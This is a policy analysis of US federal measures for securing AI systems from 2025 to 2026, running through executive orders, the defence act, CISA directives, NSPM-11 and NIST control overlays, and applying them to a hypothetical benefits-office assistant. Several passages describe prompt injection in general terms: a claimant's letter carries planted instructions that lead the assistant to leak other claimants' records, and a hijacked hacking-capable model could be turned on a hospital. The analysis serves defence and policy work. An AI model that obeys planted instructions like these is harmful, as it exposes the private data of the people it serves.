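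The order's section on AI was mostly about using AI for cyber defence. It planned a trial in the energy industry, a Pentagon programme and better data for researchers. It also prioritized research on securing AI-written code, designing secure AI systems and recovering from incidents that involve AI. It gave the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence 150 days, until 15 June 2025, to include AI software vulnerabilities in their existing vulnerability management.

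Nine days before that deadline, Trump issued Executive Order 14306, the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which amended Biden's order without revoking it. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2025) notes that it kept many of the earlier aims but narrowed the instructions. The new order removed the energy trial, the Pentagon programme, the research priorities and CISA's checks on vendors' attestations. NIST still had to update the software framework and add advice on patching to SP 800-53.

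Trump kept two provisions on AI. One gave researchers access to existing data on cyber defence. The other, the vulnerability clause, kept its wording almost entirely, but with a new deadline of 1 November 2025 and more White House officials to consult.

The clause is close to what security firms wanted, but the letters they sent about Trump's planned AI Action Plan came too late to be the reason for it. Biden had signed the original in January 2025, and Protect AI, for example, wrote in March. Firms' letters from 2023 may have had some influence, but CrowdStrike's contained little about protecting AI.

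### Managing an AI vulnerability in practice

Vulnerability management is the routine an organisation uses to learn about flaws in its software, decide which are urgent, fix them and record what it did. The clause extends this routine to AI, including tracking and reporting incidents. It also covers sharing "indicators of compromise", traces of an attack that others can look for, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file.

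Some attacks on AI fit this routine well. When the malicious torchtriton package got into PyTorch in December 2022, a security team could search its machines for the package by name, remove it and replace any keys it might have taken. Agencies can also share the fingerprint of a model file that contains hidden commands.

The clause is a poor fit for a hostile letter to the benefits office. The attacker can reword the letter, so its fingerprint is almost useless, and the vendor may have no patch for the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. The security team could still sensibly record which model and tools were involved, warn other agencies, and switch off the search tool until programmers had limited it to one record per case. But the clause gives no guidance on flaws that nobody can patch.

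The office would also need to know which components its assistant contains. If a warning came out about a package that reads scans, someone would have to know whether the assistant used it. For a rented system, only the vendor might be able to answer.

The clause binds only the three officials it names. It doesn't apply directly to the benefits office, though Homeland Security could pass the change on through CISA's advice and directives. The order exempts national security systems, so at the Pentagon the clause covers routine business systems but not the most sensitive networks. The clause doesn't require a public report, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the three officials met the November deadline.

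### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, the plan's goals are non-binding, and it emphasises speed and removing regulations. The plan urges operators of critical infrastructure to defend themselves with AI. It also recognises that AI systems can themselves be hacked and manipulated, according to CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*.

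To address that weakness, the plan calls for AI that is "secure by design", meaning that makers build security in instead of leaving it to customers. For the benefits office, this could mean an assistant that can open only one record at a time by default, so that nobody has to find the right setting. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* lists two much less direct measures under this heading, neither of which gives civilian offices a task. The Pentagon is to refine its frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI, and the intelligence agencies are to publish a standard on AI assurance, or ways of checking that a system can be trusted.

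The plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which operators of critical infrastructure would learn about AI-related threats. Banks and other industries already have centres of this kind. "AI-related" can cover both attacks on AI and attacks that use it, so the centre could be useful even if it gathered little information about hijacked assistants.

Civilian agencies have more to gain from a change to CISA's playbooks, its step-by-step instructions for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities. The plan called for CISA to add risks specific to AI, and for agencies' chief information security officers to coordinate with officials such as chief AI officers. If the benefits office's AI assistant sent one claimant's payment history to another, the security officer would find nothing irregular in the logs and might blame a clerk. An AI officer would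 be more likely to check what the incoming letter said.

White House officials expected to carry out the AI Action Plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Trump signed three executive orders to go with it, on ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, faster approval of data centres, and AI exports. None was about protecting AI systems, which suggests that this ranked low among the plan's aims.

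Firms more plausibly influenced the plan than the June order, because OSTP had asked for comments to help write the plan. The AI-ISAC resembles the information sharing that many firms wanted the government to organise. But it also follows older centres in other industries, and federal efforts to promote secure-by-design AI were under way before the plan. The resemblance alone doesn't show that any particular letter changed the text. Palo Alto Networks' roadmap for "Secure AI by Design" can't have influenced the plan, since the company published the roadmap four months later.

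### Congress and the military

Congress put AI security into statute through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes every year to set military policy. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI used in the Defense Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the policy must build on existing cybersecurity frameworks and address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* adds that the policy must cover staff training and security over a system's whole life.

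The department had 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to write the policy. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also gives a 31 August 2026 deadline for a report on threats and safeguards, but that date comes from a machine-generated summary that the database's editors had not yet reviewed.

Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, the framework must weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit. Under the act, the department must then write the framework into its purchasing rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which assesses defence contractors' security. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the requirements would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.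 A company that hosts a military chatbot could therefore lose business if it failed to protect the model. But contractors have nothing new to comply with until the Pentagon finishes the framework and changes its rules.

The act also called for a way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon develops or buys, with security requirements and testing procedures, by June 2027. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that the Biden administration had produced a framework for AI risks in national security. Trump had not rescinded it by December 2025, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon would use it.

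A future president could revoke Order 14306 on his first day, as Trump did with 14110, but only Congress can repeal these sections. However, they cover only the military and its suppliers, so the benefits office would gain from them only if its vendor also sold to the Pentagon and gave both customers the same product.

Protect AI told OSTP in March 2025 that the military needed software to block unsafe models, and the act deals with some of the same dangers. This similarity is weak evidence that the company influenced Congress, because its letter went to the White House and data poisoning was already a standard entry in NIST's taxonomy of attacks. The company may have influenced Congress in some other way.

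### The 2026 cyber strategy

On 6 March 2026, Trump released a national cybersecurity strategy with six pillars. In the first, the White House (2026) promised to use "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" against adversaries. AI is a smaller part of the strategy. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) lists securing AI systems among the priorities for modernisation. According to SecurityWeek, the parts to secure are data centres, models and datasets, which the strategy together calls the AI technology stack.

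This is broader than the vulnerability clause because it includes training data and models as well as software flaws. It leaves out how agencies should secure them and by when. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) noted that the National Cyber Director had promised an action plan but that none appeared with the strategy. Its summary of the six pillars mentions using AI to defend federal networks and promoting it abroad, but not protecting it.

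The research service found that each pillar resembled earlier policy. However, Biden's 2023 strategy sought companies' help in building more secure products, while Trump's offers them incentives to find and disrupt hostile networks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the strategy treats cybersecurity as a domain of conflict, in which the country must confront its adversaries and sometimes punish them. Confronting adversaries would not fix a vendor's poorly secured AI assistant.

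CrowdStrike asked in December 2025 for AI security to be fundamental to the government's programme for exporting "full-stack" American AI. The strategy uses similar language, but Trump's export order had already used the idea of a full stack that July, so the company may have been repeating the government's words.

### What two administrations kept

The table follows each measure from the Biden administration to March 2026.

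| Measure | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework for secure software | Created after Order 14028; companion for generative AI ordered in 2023 | Update of the general framework ordered in June 2025 |
| CISA checks on vendors' attestations | Ordered in January 2025 | Removed in June 2025 |
| AI flaws in vulnerability management | Ordered in January 2025 | Kept, with a later deadline |
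| Research priority on designing secure AI | Ordered in January 2025 | Removed from the order in June 2025 |
| Company reports on protecting weights | Ordered in October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Mandatory AI guidelines for critical infrastructure | Planned in October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI for cyber defence | Trials and research data | Trials removed; general aim kept and promoted |

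Trump mostly kept instructions to the government itself and dropped those that made companies report to it or prove their claims. The main exception is the defence act, which will eventually bind contractors. This pattern fits both his preference for deregulation and what most of the trade associations wanted, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Trump also kept the one clause in Biden's last cybersecurity order that told agencies to deal with flaws in AI software, so the pattern doesn't show that he considered the security of AI unimportant.

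Some of what Trump revoked in Biden's Executive Order 14110 came back in a weaker form. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that certain tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, resemble those in Biden's order. But the new order relies on the cooperation of the developers of the most powerful models, whom Biden had required to report to the government.

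## Do the current federal orders protect AI systems, or protect other systems from AI?

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, mostly protects ordinary computer systems from attackers who use AI. Only one clause in the three-page text (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for protecting an AI model, and those conditions apply to models that developers let the government examine before release. A memorandum that Trump signed three days later does much more for the security of AI, but it covers only the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, so it does not apply to a benefits office, for example.

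The order's statement of policy is broader than its clauses. The stated policy is to harden government and private systems, protect American intellectual property from theft and develop AI-enabled capabilities. The aim of preventing theft would cover stolen model weights. But the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the defence of federal networks first among its measures. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as hardening federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and working with companies to strengthen AI security. The clauses contain plenty on federal infrastructure but little on work with companies.

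### Order 14409, clause by clause

The table sorts the order's 14 working clauses by the three jobs described earlier: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). The dates are the order's 30-day and 60-day deadlines, counted from 2 June 2026.

| Clause | Who must act | By | Task | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Prioritise the defence of the most sensitive government networks | Thwart |
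| 2(b) | Secretary of War | 2 July | Prioritise the defence of the War Department's systems | Thwart |
| 2(c)(i) | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July | Issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies | Thwart |
| 2(c)(ii) | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July | Set up or expand programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools | Defend |
| 2(c)(iii) | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July | Help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models | Defend |
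| 2(d) | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | 2 July | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Defend |
| 2(e) | OMB | 2 July | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Defend |
| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | None in particular |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Create classified tests of models' hacking ability and a threshold | Thwart |
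| 3(b)(i) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Let developers ask whether a model passes the threshold | Thwart |
| 3(b)(ii) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Arrange early government access to such models | Thwart, with conditions that serve Secure |
| 3(b)(iii) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Choose, with developers, the partners who get early access | Defend |
| 3(c) | Nobody | None | Rule out reading section 3 as a licensing scheme | None |
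| 4 | Attorney General | None | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Thwart |

Seven clauses mainly serve Thwart, five serve Defend and two serve none of the three. Secure appears only in the conditions on early access.

Someone could reasonably sort the first three clauses differently. They don't mention AI, and they count as Thwart mainly because the order puts them under the heading "Upgrading American Systems for Advanced AI". They also cover every information system in the agencies concerned, including the benefits assistant, so they could count as Secure as well. But by that reasoning any federal password rule since 2014 would also count as Secure, and the category would stop being useful.

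These clauses are also vague. The first two require officials to "prioritize" defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", which they could do with an internal memo. The third is more concrete because it calls for binding directives.

Clause 2(c)(iii) could increase the number of AI systems that need protection. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including, where appropriate, covered frontier models, which are by definition unusually good at hacking. A hospital could use one to find weaknesses in its own network, but an attacker who hijacked the model with a planted instruction could use its hacking ability against the hospital from inside that network. The clause sets no safeguards against this, though CISA could add some in its guidance. Small hospitals are probably among the organisations least able to write their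 own.

### The clearinghouse

Clause 2(d) gives the Treasury the lead on an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate scanning of software, find and confirm flaws, and decide which patches matter most. Without coordination, ten companies with capable models might all scan the same popular package and send its two volunteer maintainers ten reports of one bug, while nobody checks an obscure package that a benefits office uses to read scanned letters.

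In July 2026 the administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already collecting reports of flaws from several industries and ranking them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, and that makers of open-source software are taking part. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it is built around VINCE, a platform for reporting flaws and coordinating the response to them.

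The announcement quotes the Secretary of War on putting cyber defence on "a wartime footing", and The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* fairly criticised it for containing much more of this language than explanation. The announcement leaves out who learns of an unpatched flaw first and how long a software maker has to fix it, which a company would want to know before handing over a list of its own weaknesses.

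Gold Eagle mainly concerns flaws that AI finds, wherever they are. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), puts it among several federal, state and private efforts to deal with how quickly advanced models now find software flaws. Some of those flaws will be in AI software. A bug in PyTorch, for example, would fit the clause, but prompt injection, which may have no patch, would not.

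Gold Eagle probably needs some AI security. The White House plans to use frontier models in the clearinghouse, which receives reports from many outside organisations. If a model reads those reports, an attacker could hide instructions in one, much as the hostile claimant did in his letter. The clearinghouse also holds details of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to criminals if they leaked. Clause 2(d) sets no security requirements for it, though the ordinary law on federal systems still applies.

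### Covered frontier models and early access

Clause 3(a) orders a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

Outsiders can't check where the threshold lies. There is some reason for secrecy, since criminals could use a published list of test results to choose which models to steal or rent. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies without learning why.

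As with CAISI's hacking tests, the benefits office would learn little about its own assistant from these, because a model below the threshold could still leak a claimant's payment history.

Under clause 3(b), developers can voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

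The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The aim is presumably to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers do, so they can find and patch their own flaws first. Thirty days is not long for this. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be using.

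The order protects AI models only in its clause on government access, which is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The clause does not define access. The requirements are very important if officials get a copy of the weights, because a federal laboratory then becomes another place from which a spy or a dishonest employee could steal them. If officials get only an account on the developer's servers, the weights stay where they were. In either case, the requirements do not protect the model once the benefits office is using it.

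Clause 3(c) prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause only governs how section 3 is read, so it doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law. It also doesn't stop an agency from refusing to buy an insecure AI assistant, because a purchasing condition is not a permit to release a model.

### Prosecutions

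Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws, including those on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, but it creates no new crimes.

The section's wording may protect AI applications a little by accident. It covers "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", and an attacker who hijacks the benefits assistant with a letter is arguably employing an AI agent, even though the agent belongs to the office. The priority would not cover someone who used a stolen password to copy a model's weights without help from AI. That theft would still be illegal, and a section written to protect AI systems would have covered it first.

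### The directives and memoranda around the order

Other measures from the same few months vary more than the order's clauses do.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Whom it binds | Main aim | What it offers AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-26-14 | 22 May | Agencies, except for national security, military and intelligence systems | Thwart | The same logging as other systems |
| NSPM-11 | 5 June | National security agencies | Faster adoption of AI, with Secure as a condition | Security practices, testing methods, help for developers |
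| CISA directive BOD 26-04 | 10 June | Civilian agencies | Thwart | Quick repair of known flaws in AI software |
| NSPM-12 | June | Agencies with national security systems | General cybersecurity | Nothing specific |
| Gold Eagle | July | Nobody | Defend | Possible help with flaws in AI software |

### Repairing the most dangerous flaws in three days

CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days after the order, so it had probably started writing the directive before the order came out. The directive tells civilian agencies which security updates to install first. The background section of CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as a reason to hurry, because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched machines. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) also quotes the agency on AI services that can help attackers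 find and exploit flaws.

For each flaw, an agency answers four yes-or-no questions. Can outsiders reach the affected machine over the internet? Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used? Could an attacker automate the whole attack? Would a successful attacker control the machine completely? CISA publishes the answers to the last three, so the agency has to work out only the first.

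Four such yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations, and the directive assigns a deadline to each, according to Tenable, which sells tools for finding flaws. If a flaw is in the catalogue and gives an attacker complete control, the agency must fix it within three days, whatever the other answers. The agency must also carry out "forensic triage", checking whether an attacker got in before the patch. Some flaws outside the catalogue also get three days, such as one that gives complete control of an internet-facing machine through an attack that a program can carry out by itself. Most others in the catalogue get 14 days, and some lesser flaws get 60. The least dangerous can wait until the machine's next major upgrade.

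The directive relaxes more deadlines than it tightens, although its three-day limit got most of the attention. When CISA tried the scheme on one large civilian agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to Tenable. CISA presents this as deliberate, since staff who don't have to fix everything at once can concentrate on the flaws attackers are likely to use.

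The directive does help AI applications whose software has an ordinary flaw. The OpenClaw flaw that let an attacker run code after a single click is in the public list of software flaws, so an agency using that assistant could look it up and get a deadline. According to social media posts collected on home.social's *#cisa*, CISA has also added to its catalogue an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models from different companies. SQL injection is a database attack that programmers know how to prevent. An agency would have at most two weeks to fix the flaw.

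The scheme does not cover prompt injection well, because its deadlines apply only to flaws that have an entry in the list. Even if a particular weakness had an entry, the answer to the question about control might understate its severity. An attacker who steers the benefits assistant gains no control over the server it runs on, so the answer might be "partly", even though the assistant can open every claimant's record.

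The directive applies to systems that other organisations run for an agency, but it binds contractors only if their contracts require it. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies must review their contracts for needed changes. FedRAMP (2026) brought forward its own rules on finding and fixing flaws in rented cloud services from 1 June 2027 to 7 December 2026, the date from which agencies must meet CISA's deadlines. Services that still don't follow the rules after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

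A company that rents the benefits office its assistant would therefore be affected by the directive through FedRAMP. It would have to assume that attackers can automate any exploit unless it has evidence that they can't, which is stricter than CISA's version. FedRAMP also lets companies reduce the danger from a flaw without fully repairing it, for example by making the flaw unreachable from the internet. That may suit AI applications better than a rule about patches, because a vendor that can't fix the model can still remove one of the model's tools.

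CISA has published guidance on protecting AI systems themselves, but agencies are not required to follow it. The same posts on home.social mention advice from CISA and its G7 partners on listing the components of an AI system. Paubox's *CISA releases open source security guidance for federal agencies* describes advice to examine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with extra care before using them on sensitive networks.

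### Keeping records of what systems do

The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), 11 days before Trump signed the order. The memorandum mentions AI in two ways, as a tool attackers use to move faster and as one agencies may use to spot them. It has no requirements specific to AI applications, such as keeping the text that goes into a model or the model's requests to use tools.

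It applies to every information system that an agency or its contractor runs, except national security, military and intelligence systems. Agencies must be able to tell from their logs which account did what and which records someone opened, changed or destroyed. In the case of the hostile letter, the logs would record the search and the posting but might not record the letter, so an investigator could see what happened but might not be able to tell why.

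A strict reading would go further, because the memorandum also requires logs that help agencies determine the "attack vector", the route an attacker took. In a prompt injection the route is the text itself, so an agency can't meet this requirement for an assistant without keeping what the model read. CISA could settle whether agencies must keep that text in the detailed logging guide that the memorandum told it to publish by 20 August 2026. Keeping every letter and reply would also create another store of private information to protect, and OMB dropped its previous logging rules partly because agencies were storing huge amounts of data without a clear use for it.

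Within 320 days of the guide's publication, agencies must reach the "Advanced" level. For each system, they must have at least 90% of its equipment and software in an inventory, and logs for at least 90% of what is in the inventory. The smallest share that must have logs is therefore:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Up to 19% of a system's components could go without logs. Inventories tend to miss things like an experimental assistant that one team set up for itself.

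### The national security memoranda

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, is the strongest evidence that the White House cares about protecting AI systems as well as stopping attackers who use AI. Most of it aims to speed up AI adoption through quicker purchasing, more computing power and more training. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment. Order 14409 has no such definition. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as an attempt to speed up adoption while hardening the systems against foreign theft and manipulation.

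Three of its instructions, all due by 3 October 2026, directly concern protecting AI systems. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the NSA had to write a joint strategy with basic AI security practices for all national security agencies. They also had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. They and the Energy Department had to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help protect the most advanced American AI.

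The partnerships could include joint red teaming, threat warnings, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. The memorandum also mentions "malicious distillation", or copying a model through its answers. Biden's Order 14110 required developers to report how they protected their model weights, while NSPM-11 offers to help protect them. Help may be more useful than a reporting requirement to a company that wants to be careful, but the government will learn nothing from a company that declines it.

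Another provision treats the supplier as a possible threat. Agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the army plans its supply flights with a rented model, the vendor must not be able to switch it off during a war. But a vendor that discovers a serious weakness might also have to leave the model in use until the government approves a replacement. The memorandum doesn't address this conflict, although the contracts could.

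The memorandum has more force than the civilian measures. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless they grant a temporary exception of up to a year.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from unintentional failures and technical malfunctions as well as attacks. That would cover an authorised assistant that wrongly changed 400 addresses, which fits awkwardly into the general legal definition of an incident. But none of the memorandum's published instructions uses the term. It may appear in the classified annex the memorandum called for, or it may be left over from an earlier draft.

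NSPM-11 replaces Biden's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance probably includes the AI risk framework whose future was unclear in December 2025. The public may not see everything that replaces it, because the strategy and the testing methods go through White House review before any publication, and some of the methods may be classified.

A second memorandum that month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), reorganises the protection of national security systems in general. It lets the Committee on National Security Systems issue binding rules for agencies and the NSA's director issue emergency directives, and it requires yearly inventories. Its only link to AI is an instruction to coordinate a report on cloud services with the plan for computing power in NSPM-11.

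Order 14306 directed agencies to include AI software flaws in their vulnerability management but exempted national security systems. A section of NSPM-12 adapts the order to those systems. It covers cloud services and secure calls but does not mention AI flaws, which is a missed opportunity. The memorandum makes NIST's cybersecurity standards the minimum for these systems unless the committee decides otherwise. If NIST finishes its safeguards for AI and the committee treats them as standards, they could become binding on the most sensitive networks before they bind civilian offices such as the benefits office.

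### Does defending ordinary systems protect AI too?

A defender of the order could reply that AI applications run on ordinary systems, so defending those systems helps protect the applications. The benefits assistant depends on servers, a database, staff passwords and third-party packages. Past incidents support this reply to some extent. The malicious package that got into PyTorch, the access tokens left in shared files and the one-click flaw in OpenClaw all exposed AI software to attack without anyone having to fool a model. An agency that patched quickly and kept good logs would be better protected against much of what has gone wrong so far.

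These measures help more against some attacks than others, though. Patching a server within three days makes it harder for a thief to break in and copy model weights. Faster patching doesn't stop a developer from installing a malicious package by mistake, but network logs might show the package sending files out. If someone quietly edits the benefits manual, the logging rules should let the agency identify the account responsible. These measures would do little against a selfie altered to fool an identity check, and almost nothing against the hostile letter.

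Quick patching can also cause small problems for AI applications. An update to the package that reads scanned letters might change the text the model receives, so the office ought to test the assistant again before relying on it. Three days leaves little time for that, but so few flaws fall into the three-day group that this is a weak objection to the directive.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with NSPM-11. National security systems already have some of the strictest ordinary protection in the government, yet the White House ordered separate security practices for the AI that national security agencies use. It is hard to see why a benefits office, which reads letters from strangers, would need such practices less.

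## How would an agency secure one AI application under federal controls?

A civilian agency secures an AI assistant through the same process it uses for a payroll database. OMB policy requires agencies to follow NIST's Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37). The agency describes the system, rates the harm a failure could cause, chooses safeguards, puts them in place, tests them, decides whether to run the system and then keeps checking it. NIST calls the framework technology-neutral, meaning agencies can apply it to any kind of system without changing it. NIST is also writing guidance specific to AI, but most of it is unfinished, and agencies don't have to use the part that adapts individual safeguards.

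Suppose the benefits office wants approval for an AI assistant that searches claimants' records and drafts replies, and hopes to later let it change addresses and mail letters.

### Describing the assistant

The office's security officer starts with a system security plan, which records what the assistant does, who uses it, what information it handles and what it connects to. The officer also draws a boundary around the parts the office is responsible for: the code, the standing instructions, the benefits manual, the search tool, the logs and the assistant's own login account. The rented model runs outside the boundary, on the vendor's servers, so the plan has to state what the office relies on the vendor to do.

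Parts of the application that don't look like software are easy to leave out of the plan. The standing instructions are a page of English, and if the plan omits them, someone could reword them without review. Control CM-2 in SP 800-53 addresses this by having an agency keep an agreed record of how a system is configured. In an annotated outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) recommends adding machine-learning libraries, model designs, data pipelines and model settings to that record. For the benefits assistant, it would make sense to add the model's version, the standing instructions and the manual.

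The agency also needs a list of the agent's tools, because assessors are unlikely to test a tool that isn't on it. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session on 5 May, suggests an inventory of every tool, add-on and outside service that an agent can reach. The essay contains ideas for discussion, not adopted guidance, but an inventory takes little work. The officer could write the worst plausible misuse beside each tool: the search tool could open any claimant's record, the address tool could redirect payments, and the posting tool could send a record to a stranger.

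### Rating the harm

Under FIPS 199, a mandatory federal standard, the office rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A reasonable rating for the assistant would be:

{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

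A leak of payment histories could lead to identity theft, and wrong records could stop someone's payments. An outage would be a minor problem as long as clerks can still answer letters by hand. The whole system takes the highest of the three ratings, so the assistant is a moderate-impact system.

Someone could argue for a high confidentiality rating, because a violent former husband could use a leaked address to find a claimant, and FIPS 199 counts danger to life as severe harm. The office could accept that rating and the extra work, or block the assistant's access to protected addresses, which would probably be cheaper.

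The rating measures potential harm but leaves out how easily an attacker could cause it. A database that only ten clerks can reach gets the same rating as an assistant that reads mail from anyone, if both handle the same records. The office has to account for the difference in a separate risk assessment, and the quality of that assessment depends heavily on whether its author understands prompt injection.

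### Choosing and tailoring the controls

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and AU for audit. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, provides baselines, or starting sets of controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and another for privacy. The moderate baseline covers logs, backups, staff training, vulnerability scanning and much else before the office adds any controls specific to AI.

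The office doesn't have to do all of this itself. It can "inherit" some controls from others. Its parent department may run a single login system for every office, and the vendor secures its own data centre and proves it through FedRAMP. But the office has to decide for itself which records the search tool may open and who may edit the manual.

The agency then tailors the controls. Many have blanks for it to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. It can also add controls, and drop those that don't apply if it explains why. Thousands of offices with similar chatbots could each do this separately, or they could share a control overlay, which is a set of controls tailored once for all of them to use.

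### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST began its overlay project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). After the president's order on terminology, it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) in October 2026. There are five planned use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes:

| Use case | What it covers | Relevance to the benefits office |
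|---|---|---|
| Generative assistant | Models that create text, images or other content from prompts | The drafting assistant |
| Predictive system | Models that forecast or classify, for example in credit decisions | A fraud-scoring model |
| Single agent | A system that decides and acts with little supervision | The assistant once it can post letters |
| Multiple agents | Several agents working together | Separate intake and payments agents |
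| Developers | Protecting models while companies build them | The vendor |

NIST has not kept to its timetable. It first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published the outline for predictive AI instead, and planned full drafts of an overview and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June). On 2 December 2026, the project page, last updated on 20 October, listed the January outline but no full public draft of any overlay.

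NIST plans to produce the predictive overlay first, then the overlays for generative AI, developers and agents, in that order. It aims to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". The office therefore has nothing official to copy for its drafting assistant, and would wait longest for advice on the riskier version that acts by itself.

The outline still shows how NIST adapts a control. Each of its 11 worked examples gives the control's name, whether the moderate baseline already includes it, the stages of a model's life it applies to, NIST's changes, and the numbers that identify the relevant attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

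The moderate baseline already includes AC-6, least privilege. NIST leaves the requirement unchanged but explains that it applies to services and AI agents as well as people, throughout the life of the model. Organisations should consider giving each training pipeline, model service and monitoring agent its own identity, and should limit service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computers. In the benefits office, the assistant would have its own account, which could read records but not change them. The attack numbers for AC-6 refer to poisoning because the outline concerns predictive models, but for the assistant the control matters more against hostile letters.

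NIST's outline partly fills in the blank in RA-5 for when to scan for vulnerabilities. It proposes scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation still sets from its own risk assessment. Scanning after changes is an improvement because a fixed yearly scan could miss a new model that arrived a week after it.

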